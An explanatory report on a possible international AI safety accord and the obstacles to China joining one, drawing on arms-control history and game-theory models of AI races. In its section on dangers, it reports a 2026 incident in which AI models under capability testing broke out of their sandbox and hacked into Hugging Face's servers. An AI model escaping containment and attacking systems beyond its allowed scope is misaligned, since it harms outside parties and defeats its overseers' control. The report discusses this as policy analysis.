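# A Global Safety Accord on Advanced AI and the Obstacles to China's Participation

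## What a global AI safety accord would be

A global AI safety accord would be an agreement between governments on how to keep the most capable artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm. "Accord" here can mean anything from a joint statement by two leaders to a treaty with inspectors. As of early December 2026, no treaty limits how powerful an AI system a company or a state may train. The United States and China build most of the leading systems, and each government says the other is the problem.

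Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model is a program that has learned from large amounts of data to write, reason, produce code and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer by itself. It stores what it has learned in billions or trillions of numbers called parameters or weights. The frontier moves every few months, which makes it hard to define in a legal text. The models covered by a rule for "the most capable models" would keep changing, and any fixed technical threshold would soon be out of date.

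### The dangers

Some of the harm would come from people misusing AI. A criminal group or a hostile state could use a model to find and exploit software flaws, or to complete steps in making a pathogen that it lacks the training to do alone. The cyber danger is already measurable. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the gains in cyber ability from two closed models of April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, as among the largest since the institute began testing.

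Loss of control is a different danger, in which a system pursues a goal in ways its operators did not intend and cannot promptly stop. Military accidents can combine human and machine error, for instance when a warning system misreads a signal and officers have minutes to decide whether to believe it.

An incident in July 2026 shows what loss of control can look like on a small scale. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was measuring how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. The models instead attacked the infrastructure around the test, got out of their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The immediate consequences were small. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. Hugging Face announced the attack on July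 16, and OpenAI revealed its part on July 21.

Experts disagree about what to call this incident. Booth cites observers who regard it as the first real-world case of a loss of control. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, that the agent had "not gone rogue" and had simply cheated at its task. OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), discusses both misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers wanted, and difficult tasks that left the models no safe exit. The label hardly matters for an accord, because on either reading software crossed from one company's test into another company's servers, and a national border would not have stopped it.

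### What governments could promise each other

Five kinds of promise come up repeatedly, and they differ greatly in how much they require governments to give up. According to Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, restraint is rational for one side only if it is confident enough that the other is restrained too. This condition applies to all five promises. Each therefore involves a sacrifice by the government that makes it and a corresponding need for verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement.

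The least demanding commitment is a promise to warn other governments of serious incidents. The government giving the warning loses some secrecy and pride, and may reveal a weakness before fixing it. The other side needs little evidence at the start, but it does need a way to interpret a year without warnings, which could mean that nothing happened or that someone hid an incident. Trust would grow mainly when a warning matched what the other side had found independently. The United States and China agreed on a direct line for such warnings in September 2026.

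Sharing test methods is riskier. A good test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons contains some of the knowledge it is meant to guard, and a government that shares its tests reveals which dangers it fears and how well it can measure them. The other government would also want to reproduce the results on the same model. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone can run or alter them. AISI could therefore test GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The strongest American models, by contrast, are closed, and an outside government gets full access only if the company grants it.

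A red line forbids a capability or a use outright. A weak one already exists. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, consider this the most significant result of the two countries' talks up to then. Neither military gave up much that it wanted, and neither can inspect the other's command systems to verify compliance. A red line on capability, such as a ban on models that can help design a pathogen, would be more demanding, because a developer that found the ability in a finished model would have to withhold or retrain an expensive product. Foreign governments would also need to see results from tests run before release, because nobody can recall published weights once others have copied them.

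Limits on training restrict the means of building stronger models. The usual measure is training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). A government that accepts a ceiling gives up the chance of a decisive lead for as long as the ceiling lasts. Its rival would need to know how many advanced chips the country has and what they are doing, and today that is hard on both sides:

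- Smuggling makes China's stock of chips uncertain. The research group behind Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought in computing power equal to about 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total. The range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.
- American developers have become more secretive. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time of several of their largest systems.
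- The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. OpenAI divided its 2025 computing power about evenly between research and serving users, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so a count of chips alone would not reveal a forbidden training run.

A ceiling would also need regular revision, because developers keep getting better results from the same hardware. Stanford HAI cites a model that has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4, a large American system, but gets comparable results on several tests.

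The most demanding promise is a halt, which would stop the training of more capable models for a set period or until governments agreed that it was safe to continue. A milder version, pacing, would deliberately slow frontier development so that safety work could keep up. Under a halt, China would give up trying to catch up with the United States, which would give up extending its lead and could lose it if China trained in secret. Each would want to know that no large training run was under way anywhere, including at sites it did not know about. A halt would be simpler to police than a ceiling in that inspectors would not have to measure each run against a limit. But they would still have to distinguish training from ordinary use, because data centres would continue to run existing models.

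A government need not start at the cheap end and climb. Wagman proposes a pact that joins shared warning signs to enforceable brakes.

### Declarations, soft law and treaties

How firmly a promise binds a state is separate from how much it demands of that state. A political declaration is a joint statement that creates no legal duty. One example is the US-led declaration on responsible military use of AI, which 55 states had endorsed according to Camp and Bachman. Soft law consists of agreed principles or standards that governments expect one another to follow without a legal obligation. It can be more detailed than a declaration, and an international body often tracks who follows it. A treaty legally binds the states that consent to it. The nuclear pledge of 2024 set a red line on a serious subject, but neither country is legally bound to respect it.

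A government usually consents to a treaty in two steps. By signing, it shows that it intends to join and accepts a modest duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. By ratifying, it accepts the treaty's obligations. An American president needs the approval of two thirds of the senators voting to ratify a treaty. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature controlled by the Communist Party, decides whether to ratify important treaties. A state can sign a treaty and leave it unratified for decades, as both countries have done with the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests.

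The United States would find it difficult to make a lasting commitment to an AI accord. A president can make a political declaration without the Senate, but a successor can drop it just as easily. President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety in January 2025. Chinese negotiators therefore have reason to ask how long an American promise would last, while the Americans have their own reasonable concern about how they would know whether China was complying.

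### Who would be missing

The United States has the strongest models and most of the hardware, but Chinese models are downloaded the most. The download figures in the table come from Hugging Face, as reported by China's trade promotion council (CCPIT) in its article *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026).

| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
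| Notable models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 | Stanford HAI |
| Highest rating in blind comparisons by users, March 2026 | 1,503 (Anthropic) | 1,449 (Alibaba) | Stanford HAI |
| Share of AI computing power added since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Downloads from Hugging Face in 2026, to mid-August | Google 418 million, Meta 227 million | Alibaba's Qwen 2.045 billion | CCPIT |

An accord without China would restrain the most capable models but not the Chinese models a few months behind them. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index of ability. In cyber ability, AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put its successor, GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model by October, six to seven months behind. If the United States and its allies agreed to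 keep a dangerous hacking ability out of general release, these figures suggest that a Chinese model with similar ability would be free to download about half a year later, and its users could remove its safeguards. The delay would give the allies useful time to repair their software, but it would not keep the ability out of circulation.

Hugging Face (2026) reported that Chinese models took 41% of downloads over the year to March 2026, but automated systems inflate the numbers, and the median model downloaded in 2025 had only about 400 million parameters. Most of this traffic has nothing to do with frontier AI. Only a small, recent part is worrying. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), from the state news agency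 Xinhua, it then ranked third in the world on an independent index, behind two closed American models.

An accord without the United States would leave out the developers of the most advanced models. Every model that led Epoch AI's index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models were seven months behind on average. The Hugging Face attack also began in an American company's test. American developers also have far more chips than Chinese companies. Analysts count chips in H100-equivalents, which, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains, compare each chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100. Five American developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) were using about 6.1 million of these at the end of 2025, according to the sum of Epoch AI's central estimates. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million. By Epoch AI's count, Chinese companies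 owned just over 5% of the total at that date, which is lower than the 10% in the table partly because it leaves out smuggled chips. If China, Europe and everyone else agreed to limit training, most of the training that the limit was meant for would continue at American companies.

### What either side would sign

Chinese officials do not reject the idea of talks, but they object to the terms. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in September 2026 that there was "a growing need" for cooperation on AI, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). In an essay that same month, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown that would require China's cooperation, while also asking Washington to slow China's progress and keep its export controls, which limit sales of advanced AI chips to China. The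 Chinese foreign ministry responded by complaining of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". A trailing country that accepts a limit on training while its rival restricts its access to chips is agreeing to stay behind. To sign an accord, Beijing might want relief from those controls, a real part in writing the rules, or some protection for its open-weight models, which Xinhua presents as a way to bring advanced AI to poorer countries.

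An accord also depends on whether Washington is offering one. In the weeks before Xi's visit that September, Trump was arguing that regulation could let China overtake the United States, and that the country in the lead "wins". A government that thinks limits would help its rival has little reason to propose them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted more American open-source models to counter the Chinese ones, which would make it harder to agree on any red line on publishing weights. OpenAI and Anthropic both favoured cooperation with China on safety, but companies cannot sign treaties. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told ABC News that a formal agreement might be close to impossible and that the two leaders did not need one yet. Sacks thought it would be enough for them to acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries.

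## Earlier technology treaties and China's record, 1946 to 2020

China has joined several agreements that restrict a dangerous technology and stayed outside several others. The terms of the agreements explain much of the difference. A government that is behind in a technology worries that a limit would keep it behind. This concern arose during the first attempt to control nuclear weapons, in 1946, three years before the People's Republic was founded.

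### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. On June 14 its representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security, and would inspect and license the rest. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its know-how. Countries that broke the rules would not be able to use a veto in the UN Security Council to escape punishment. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces his speech.

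The order of the steps favored the United States. One of the authority's earliest tasks would be a complete survey of the world's uranium and thorium, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory near the beginning and could not have made its mines secret again. The Americans would release their secrets in stages. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe this as a "hidden U.S. veto" because Washington would give up little in the early stages and could abandon the process halfway through with little loss.

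Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy every bomb within three months of the treaty taking effect. A committee under the Security Council would monitor compliance, permanent members would keep their veto, and each country would punish its own offenders under its own laws. The Americans would have disarmed before they knew whether anyone else was building a bomb. They were also withdrawing troops from Europe while Soviet troops remained, and according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, they refused to surrender the bomb without adequate controls.

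On December 30 the Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss 1946, *New York Herald Tribune*). The Soviet veto in the Security Council stopped it from going further.

The Baruch Plan would probably have failed on any terms, though its actual terms gave Stalin a respectable reason to refuse. He had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko concluded forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe add that by mid-1946 the American administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda. The Soviet cables discussed in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* give some support to the view that fairer terms would have worked. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, publicly attacked the plan as a device for keeping the American monopoly, but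 in November 1946 Stalin approved a Soviet call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, after a scientific adviser warned that Moscow looked as if it opposed verification altogether.

### The agreements China joined

In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons everywhere except underground. China, which was a year away from its first test, refused to sign. It denounced the treaty as an attempt to preserve a nuclear monopoly and has never joined.

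The **Non-Proliferation Treaty** of 1968 set different rules for countries with and without nuclear weapons. Those that had tested one before 1967 could keep their arsenals if they did not help others get the bomb. All other members had to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, as Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* explains, they got help with civilian nuclear power and a promise from the nuclear states to negotiate disarmament "in good faith", with no timeline. China did not help write the treaty. The government in Taiwan held China's seat at the UN until 1971 and signed the treaty in China's name.

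China called the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminatory for two decades before joining it in March 1992. By then it had little to lose by joining. Because it had first tested a bomb in October 1964, it qualified as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, so it could keep its warheads and did not have to admit inspectors to its weapons plants. It had already joined the IAEA in 1984 and, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, had voluntarily placed its civilian nuclear sites under inspection. Its new obligation was to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, which was also in China's interest by then.

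The American government's record of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* includes China's statement on joining. China presented the decision as a response to the wishes of countries without nuclear weapons, and called on the countries with the largest arsenals to go first in ending production and making drastic cuts. It also asked for an international agreement that no nuclear state would use nuclear weapons first. China made none of these requests a condition of joining. It was still promoting a no-first-use treaty in 2025, when Alberque (2025) objected that the treaty would cover only the five nuclear states recognised by the 1968 treaty, and not the other countries that have since built nuclear weapons.

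Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, link China's decision to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 to its diplomatic campaign to repair its reputation after the Tiananmen killings of 1989. *A subtle call to greatness* gives the more general reason that, after the Cold War, countries outside the treaty could no longer escape American pressure by playing one superpower off against the other. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of a later book, *Reluctant Restraint*, Medeiros credits patient American diplomacy with persuading Chinese officials that proliferation was dangerous. These explanations are compatible, but the first two depend on a China that was isolated and much weaker than the United States, and Washington cannot count on either condition now.

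The **Montreal Protocol** of 1987, which phases out the gases that destroy the ozone layer, is the clearest case of China setting a price for joining a treaty. China wanted refrigerators for a billion people, and the cheap way to make them used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). The original text gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but that was not enough for China or India, which pressed for money to pay for the switch. In June 1990, governments meeting in London created a fund of $160 million for three years, to grow to $240 million if the two countries joined. China joined in June 1991. Countries that stayed out also faced restrictions on trading the gases with members.

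Scientists later detected a violation of the Montreal Protocol in China without entering the country. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned gases, had been rising for several years. In 2019 researchers used air samples taken in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% of the rise to eastern China. Chinese authorities tightened enforcement, and emissions fell back.

The **Chemical Weapons Convention**, which China signed in 1993 and ratified in April 1997, requires every member, without exception, to destroy its chemical weapons. Inspectors visit both former weapons sites and ordinary commercial chemical plants. China took part in the negotiations in Geneva and got a provision it badly wanted, which requires countries to clear up chemical weapons they abandoned on foreign soil. Japan had left hundreds of thousands of shells in China in 1945.

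This was a large step for a military that dislikes being watched. Gill and Medeiros attribute this to a belief that hiding one's strength helps deter an enemy, and to a fear of revealing weaknesses. Political disputes can interrupt even limited disclosure. China stopped reporting its arms trade to a UN register in the late 1990s because the United States had listed its arms sales to Taiwan there. But China let the inspectors in when the rules applied equally to all countries, including the United States.

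The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the closest precedent in China's record for a limit on training AI models. By 1996 the United States had carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests and China about 45. A ban would stop both from testing and leave the United States with far more data. Gill and Medeiros write that by signing, China agreed multilaterally for the first time to cap its own weapons under verifiable conditions, and that its weapons scientists had deep reservations.

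Countries that China wanted on its side pressed it to stop testing nuclear weapons. Japan suspended its grant aid after a Chinese test in May 1995. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, to the west of the test site, protested, and so did much of the developing world, whose cause Beijing claimed to champion. After France finished testing in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. It held its last test that July and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on September 24, the day it opened for signature. The Arms Control Association's *CTB Treaty Signatories and Ratifiers* (1997) lists 71 signatures that day, including those of all five declared nuclear powers.

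China also bargained hard over the text. When the talks began in 1994, the American and Chinese positions "appeared irreconcilable" (Medeiros 2001). Chinese negotiators feared that rivals would use on-site inspections to spy, and under the final text an inspection requires approval from 30 of the 51 members of a governing council. *China and the CTBT Negotiations* records that Beijing was still not entirely satisfied but thought this was the best result it could get.

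The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never taken effect because 44 named states must ratify it first, and China and the United States are among those that have not. The US Senate refused its consent in October 1999. Russia ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to "mirror" the American position, according to the Arms Control Association. A network of sensors already monitors for nuclear explosions, but nobody can order an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force.

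### Missiles and the three-way talks

The Missile Technology Control Regime is an informal group, not a treaty. Seven rich countries founded it in 1987 and agreed not to export missiles that could carry a 500-kilogram payload 300 kilometres, or the main parts for them. China promised in late 1991 and early 1992 to follow the group's guidelines in exchange for the United States lifting sanctions.

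China's promise covered the original 1987 guidelines but not the annex that lists the components they apply to. Gill and Medeiros report that Chinese companies then sold Iran machine tools, gyroscopes and test equipment. Chinese officials said that much of this help was for a missile with a range of only 180 kilometres, which fell below the limit. The Americans suspected that the same equipment would help Iran build longer-range missiles. Similar disputes followed other private assurances. In 1997 China promised in writing to start no new nuclear projects with Iran. American officials said that a planned sale of two reactors was over, while China officially described it as "suspended". Still, the pressure had some effect. The CIA found in 1998 that China had apparently stopped sending Iran two types of anti-ship missile, as promised.

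In 2004 China applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime. New members need the consent of all existing ones, and China did not get it, mainly because the United States doubted that Beijing could or would control its exporters. China was therefore expected to follow rules that it had not written and could not vote on.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, was due to expire in February 2021. In 2019 and 2020 the Trump administration hoped to replace it with a treaty that included China, but China refused. In January 2020 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that the United States had 5,800 warheads, Russia 6,375 and China 320. Fu Cong, the head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, said in July that China would happily join the talks if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level, but that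 everyone knew it would not.

The gap between the American and Chinese arsenals left little to negotiate. An equal ceiling near the American level would have encouraged China to build thousands of warheads, and a ceiling at existing numbers would have made its inferiority legally binding. In the early 1980s, according to Gill and Medeiros, China said it would consider joining talks once the superpowers had halved their arsenals; by 1988 it wanted "drastic" cuts. The two had cut by much more than half by 2020, but China still refused to join. It was also expanding its own stockpile, which had reached about 600 warheads by January 2025. American officials could reasonably suspect that Beijing was using its small arsenal as an excuse to avoid limits while it built more.

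*China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) argues that China has shown more restraint than it gets credit for and has long backed kinds of arms control that Washington rejects.

| Agreement | China's decision | Was China behind? | Money or exemption? | Did China help write it? | Can others check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Joined 1991 | Yes, in substitute chemicals | Both | Partly, in the 1990 changes | Yes, from air samples |
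| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Joined 1992 | Yes, in warheads | Exemption: it kept its weapons | No | Civilian sites only |
| Test Ban Treaty | Signed 1996, not ratified | Yes, in test data | No | Yes | Yes, by sensors; no inspections yet |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Ratified 1997 | Not clearly | No, but Japan must clear its old shells | Yes | Yes, by inspection |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Pledges 1991–92; failed application 2004 | Yes, in influence over the rules | Relief from US sanctions | No | Mostly by foreign intelligence |
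| Three-way nuclear talks | Refused 2019–20 | Yes, by roughly 20 to 1 | None on offer | No text to write | Never settled |

China never accepted a lower legal limit than the United States in these agreements, although six cases are too few to establish a rule. It received money and extra time under the Montreal Protocol and kept its nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it received no such concessions when it signed the test ban and the chemical weapons treaty. A common ceiling on training compute would also set equal legal limits. However, it would resemble the test ban, because the United States would keep the stronger models it had already trained and everything it had learned from them. China signed the test ban after finishing its own tests and, thirty years later, has still not ratified it.

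### How well the comparison fits AI

Researchers dispute whether nuclear history is useful for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics cited in the review object that a nuclear weapon is a single kind of military device, whereas AI is a general technology with uses across the economy. They add that software is hard to detect, private firms do much of the research, and experts disagree about the dangers.

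Copying is the most serious of these differences. A country that obtains a bomb design still needs uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and hard to make, but a country that obtains the weights of a finished model already has the model. The 1968 treaty could slow the spread of nuclear weapons by monitoring materials, but copying a file uses up no material that inspectors could monitor. Chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium because, as CyberScoop points out, only a handful of companies make the most advanced ones, while data and algorithms are almost impossible to control. Unlike uranium, though, chips give off no detectable radiation, and limiting them cannot stop people from using a model once its developer has published the weights.

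The overlap between civilian and military uses is less new. Many of the chemicals used to make nerve gas are also used in pesticides and plastics, and private companies make them. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this by listing dangerous substances and sending inspectors to the factories that handle them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) ranks it with the Non-Proliferation Treaty among the strongest precedents for enforceable rules on AI. The convention may be the better precedent, because it puts the same ban on every member and covers private industry. Its weak point is that a list suits AI less well than nerve agents, whose chemistry is fixed, because the most advanced AI systems keep changing.

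Companies also held the technology in the ozone case, but there it made agreement easier. A few large chemical firms made most of the world's CFCs and could sell the replacements. AI developers have no safer product of equal value to sell instead. The chemical firms were also not racing to build something their governments thought might decide a war.

Hatz does not deny the differences but argues that they matter less than critics suppose. In Hatz's view, a failed plan can still serve as a warning, governments can use deterrence theory to describe a rivalry even when the weapons differ, and the radical proposals of 1946 make it easier to discuss radical proposals now. This defence is sound but limited. The Baruch Plan's failure is a reason not to ask a rival to open up first, even though software is unlike uranium. But anyone who wants to copy the IAEA must still show that inspectors would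 have something to inspect. Baker, whose study is included in the review, is fairly hopeful that they would, provided that governments concentrate on chips and prepare the methods early.

Zaidi and Dafoe, who helped revive interest in the Baruch Plan, identify a difference between nuclear weapons and AI that matters for China. The value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can be sure of hitting back after an attack. Thousands more warheads then add little, which is why China could accept having a few hundred for decades while its rivals had many thousands. Nobody has found a similar plateau for AI. If each gain in ability brings a further military or economic advantage, a country that is behind cannot safely stay there, and a limit that freezes the gap would hurt it more than the test ban did.

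The United States would also give up more than it has before. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) holds that governments weigh a weapon's military value against its horror, and need a limit they can define and check. Chemical weapons were horrible and, for a country with nuclear bombs, not very useful. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. China's record fits this. Refrigerators could run on other gases, and by 1996 nuclear states could maintain their warheads without testing, by using computer simulations and old test data. A government that stopped training stronger AI models would have no comparable substitute.

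## Models of why rivals race, 2013 to 2026

Two governments can fear the same AI accident and still race in ways that make it more likely. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains how. In the simplest model, each side chooses to race or show restraint without knowing the other's choice.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a lead in AI is worth 10 to either side and falling behind is worth 1. Parity is worth 6 if both sides hold back and 5 if both race, because racing is expensive. A disaster subtracts 20 from each side's payoff, whoever causes it.

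If the chance of disaster is 10% when one side races, racing alone is worth 10 minus a tenth of 20, which is 8. The table gives the other payoffs, first for a technology with a 10% chance of disaster if one side races and 15% if both do, then for one with chances of 25% and 30%.

| What a side does | Value without a disaster | Payoff at 10% and 15% | Payoff at 25% and 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races while the other holds back | 10 | 8 | 5 |
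| Holds back, and so does the other | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Races, and so does the other | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| Holds back while the other races | 1 | −1 | −4 |

At the lower risk, each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does. It gets 8 instead of 6 if the other side holds back, and 2 instead of −1 if the other side races. Both therefore race and get 2, although each would get 6 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust does not solve it, because a side that is certain its rival will hold back still does better by racing.

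At the higher risk, racing alone brings only 5, so a side should hold back if it expects the other to do the same, but should still race if it expects a race, since −1 is better than −4. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but may each leave to chase a hare if they doubt the others.

Let p be the probability that each side assigns to the other holding back. Holding back has an expected payoff of 6p − 4(1 − p), or 10p − 4. Racing has an expected payoff of 5p − (1 − p), or 6p − 1. Holding back is at least as good as racing when 10p − 4 ≥ 6p − 1, which means that p must be at least 0.75. A government that is only 70% sure its rival will hold back will therefore race, even though it would prefer that both sides held back.

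The game changes from one type to the other when the risk from a single racer passes 20%, because racing alone is then worth less than 6. But in both cases, fear alone does not make either side stop first, because the second racer adds only five percentage points of risk. That lowers its payoff by 1, while avoiding falling behind raises it by 4.

Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma can sustain cooperation if they face the choice repeatedly. Suppose they choose every year, and a side that cheats gets 8 once and then 2 a year forever, because the other side races from then on. Each side does better by keeping the bargain if it values next year at least a third as much as this year. But the threat of future racing does not deter cheating if the first lead is permanent or the first disaster is final.

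### Cutting corners to win

Real developers can race to varying degrees, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each team choose how much safety to give up. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and the team picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, always wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner at 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

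Some of the results are what one would expect. Lower enmity makes disaster less likely, and so does a wider range of capability, because there is less to gain from skimping on safety when skill decides the race. The surprise concerns information. For two teams, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1, capability up to 2 | Enmity 0.5, capability up to 1 |
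|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 42% |

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, has an even chance of winning anyway, so it has little reason to risk disaster. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if that capability is low. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader runs a 70% risk of disaster. Public knowledge is still the safer of the two in the last column, where enmity is lower, so the paper does not support secrecy in general.

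Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the top score always wins and add a "decisiveness" parameter for how much a small lead raises the chance of victory. When capabilities are public, rivals who are far apart compete less, while rivals who are close cut corners. The second effect outweighs the first only if the race is very decisive. In the case they plot, this begins at the level of decisiveness where a team ahead by 0.1, with capabilities running up to 1.44, would win about 65% of the time.

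The historical cases include the missile race of the late 1950s. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and American officers privately believed that they were far behind. Washington rushed its own programme rather than giving up, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The other cases also fit the model, but they were chosen as illustrations, so they are weak evidence that it would predict a new race.

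The gap between the United States and China is fairly small and fairly public, since the best open-weight models trail by months and anyone can test them. A small, public gap is the dangerous combination if the race is decisive, and nobody knows whether it is. The result also matters for what an accord should reveal, because a government in a stag hunt needs to know whether its rival is holding back, which is different from knowing how good the rival's models are. It can learn something about both by counting chips.

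A bigger American lead would not necessarily be safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a lagging state leaves a risky technology alone until it catches up, provided the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise an earlier version of that work as finding that a wider gap means more risk when hostility is high.

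### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) dispute the argument that the United States must build superintelligence before China does. They define superintelligence as AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. For the sake of argument, they accept that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are informed, rational and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that these assumptions make racing a terrible idea.

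If one state's AI project could neutralise another's nuclear deterrent, the other has reason to attack the data centres before the project is finished. The racing state could avoid an attack in three ways. Its rivals might not have noticed what superintelligence means, but then there is no race to win. It might hide the project, though this is unlikely at that scale. Or its rivals might think they can still win, but then the race is too close to leave time for safety.

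A decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in AI capability, because rivals could keep up with gradual gains. A sudden leap also leaves the least time to develop ways to control the AI. Even a controlled superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it the same advantage over their own legislature and courts.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would prefer mutual restraint, which makes the race a stag hunt (they call it a trust dilemma). They argue that checks on compliance can therefore be far from perfect. But in their own examples, how sure each side must be of the other depends heavily on the payoffs. One example gives 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a joint race and 0 for restraint alone, so each side needs to be only 11% sure that the other will hold back. In another, America sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and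 a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. They accept that a state concerned only with survival would go ahead. Given the same 10% risk of losing control, it would have to be more than 90% sure that China would not build one before it stopped. Their argument needs the risks of war and of a domestic power grab to lower that threshold, and nobody has a good estimate of either risk.

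*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma, and it warns against reading much into payoff numbers beyond their order. The order is enough to tell the two games apart, but a government that already believes it is in a stag hunt also has to consider the sizes of the payoffs, because the confidence it needs depends on them. If the loss from a disaster is 40 instead of 20 in the higher-risk case of the worked example, the required confidence falls from 75% to 25%, so two officials who rank every outcome the same way could still disagree about whether to sign.

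Katzke and Futerman think that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian uses are nearly impossible to tell apart. They are more hopeful about a ban on superintelligence projects, which they expect to look different from ordinary AI work.

### Models from 2026

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a contest between states in which one is ahead. Each state either pauses or races, and a racer that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The paper examines how bad the catastrophe must be, compared with the value of winning safely, for pausing to make sense.

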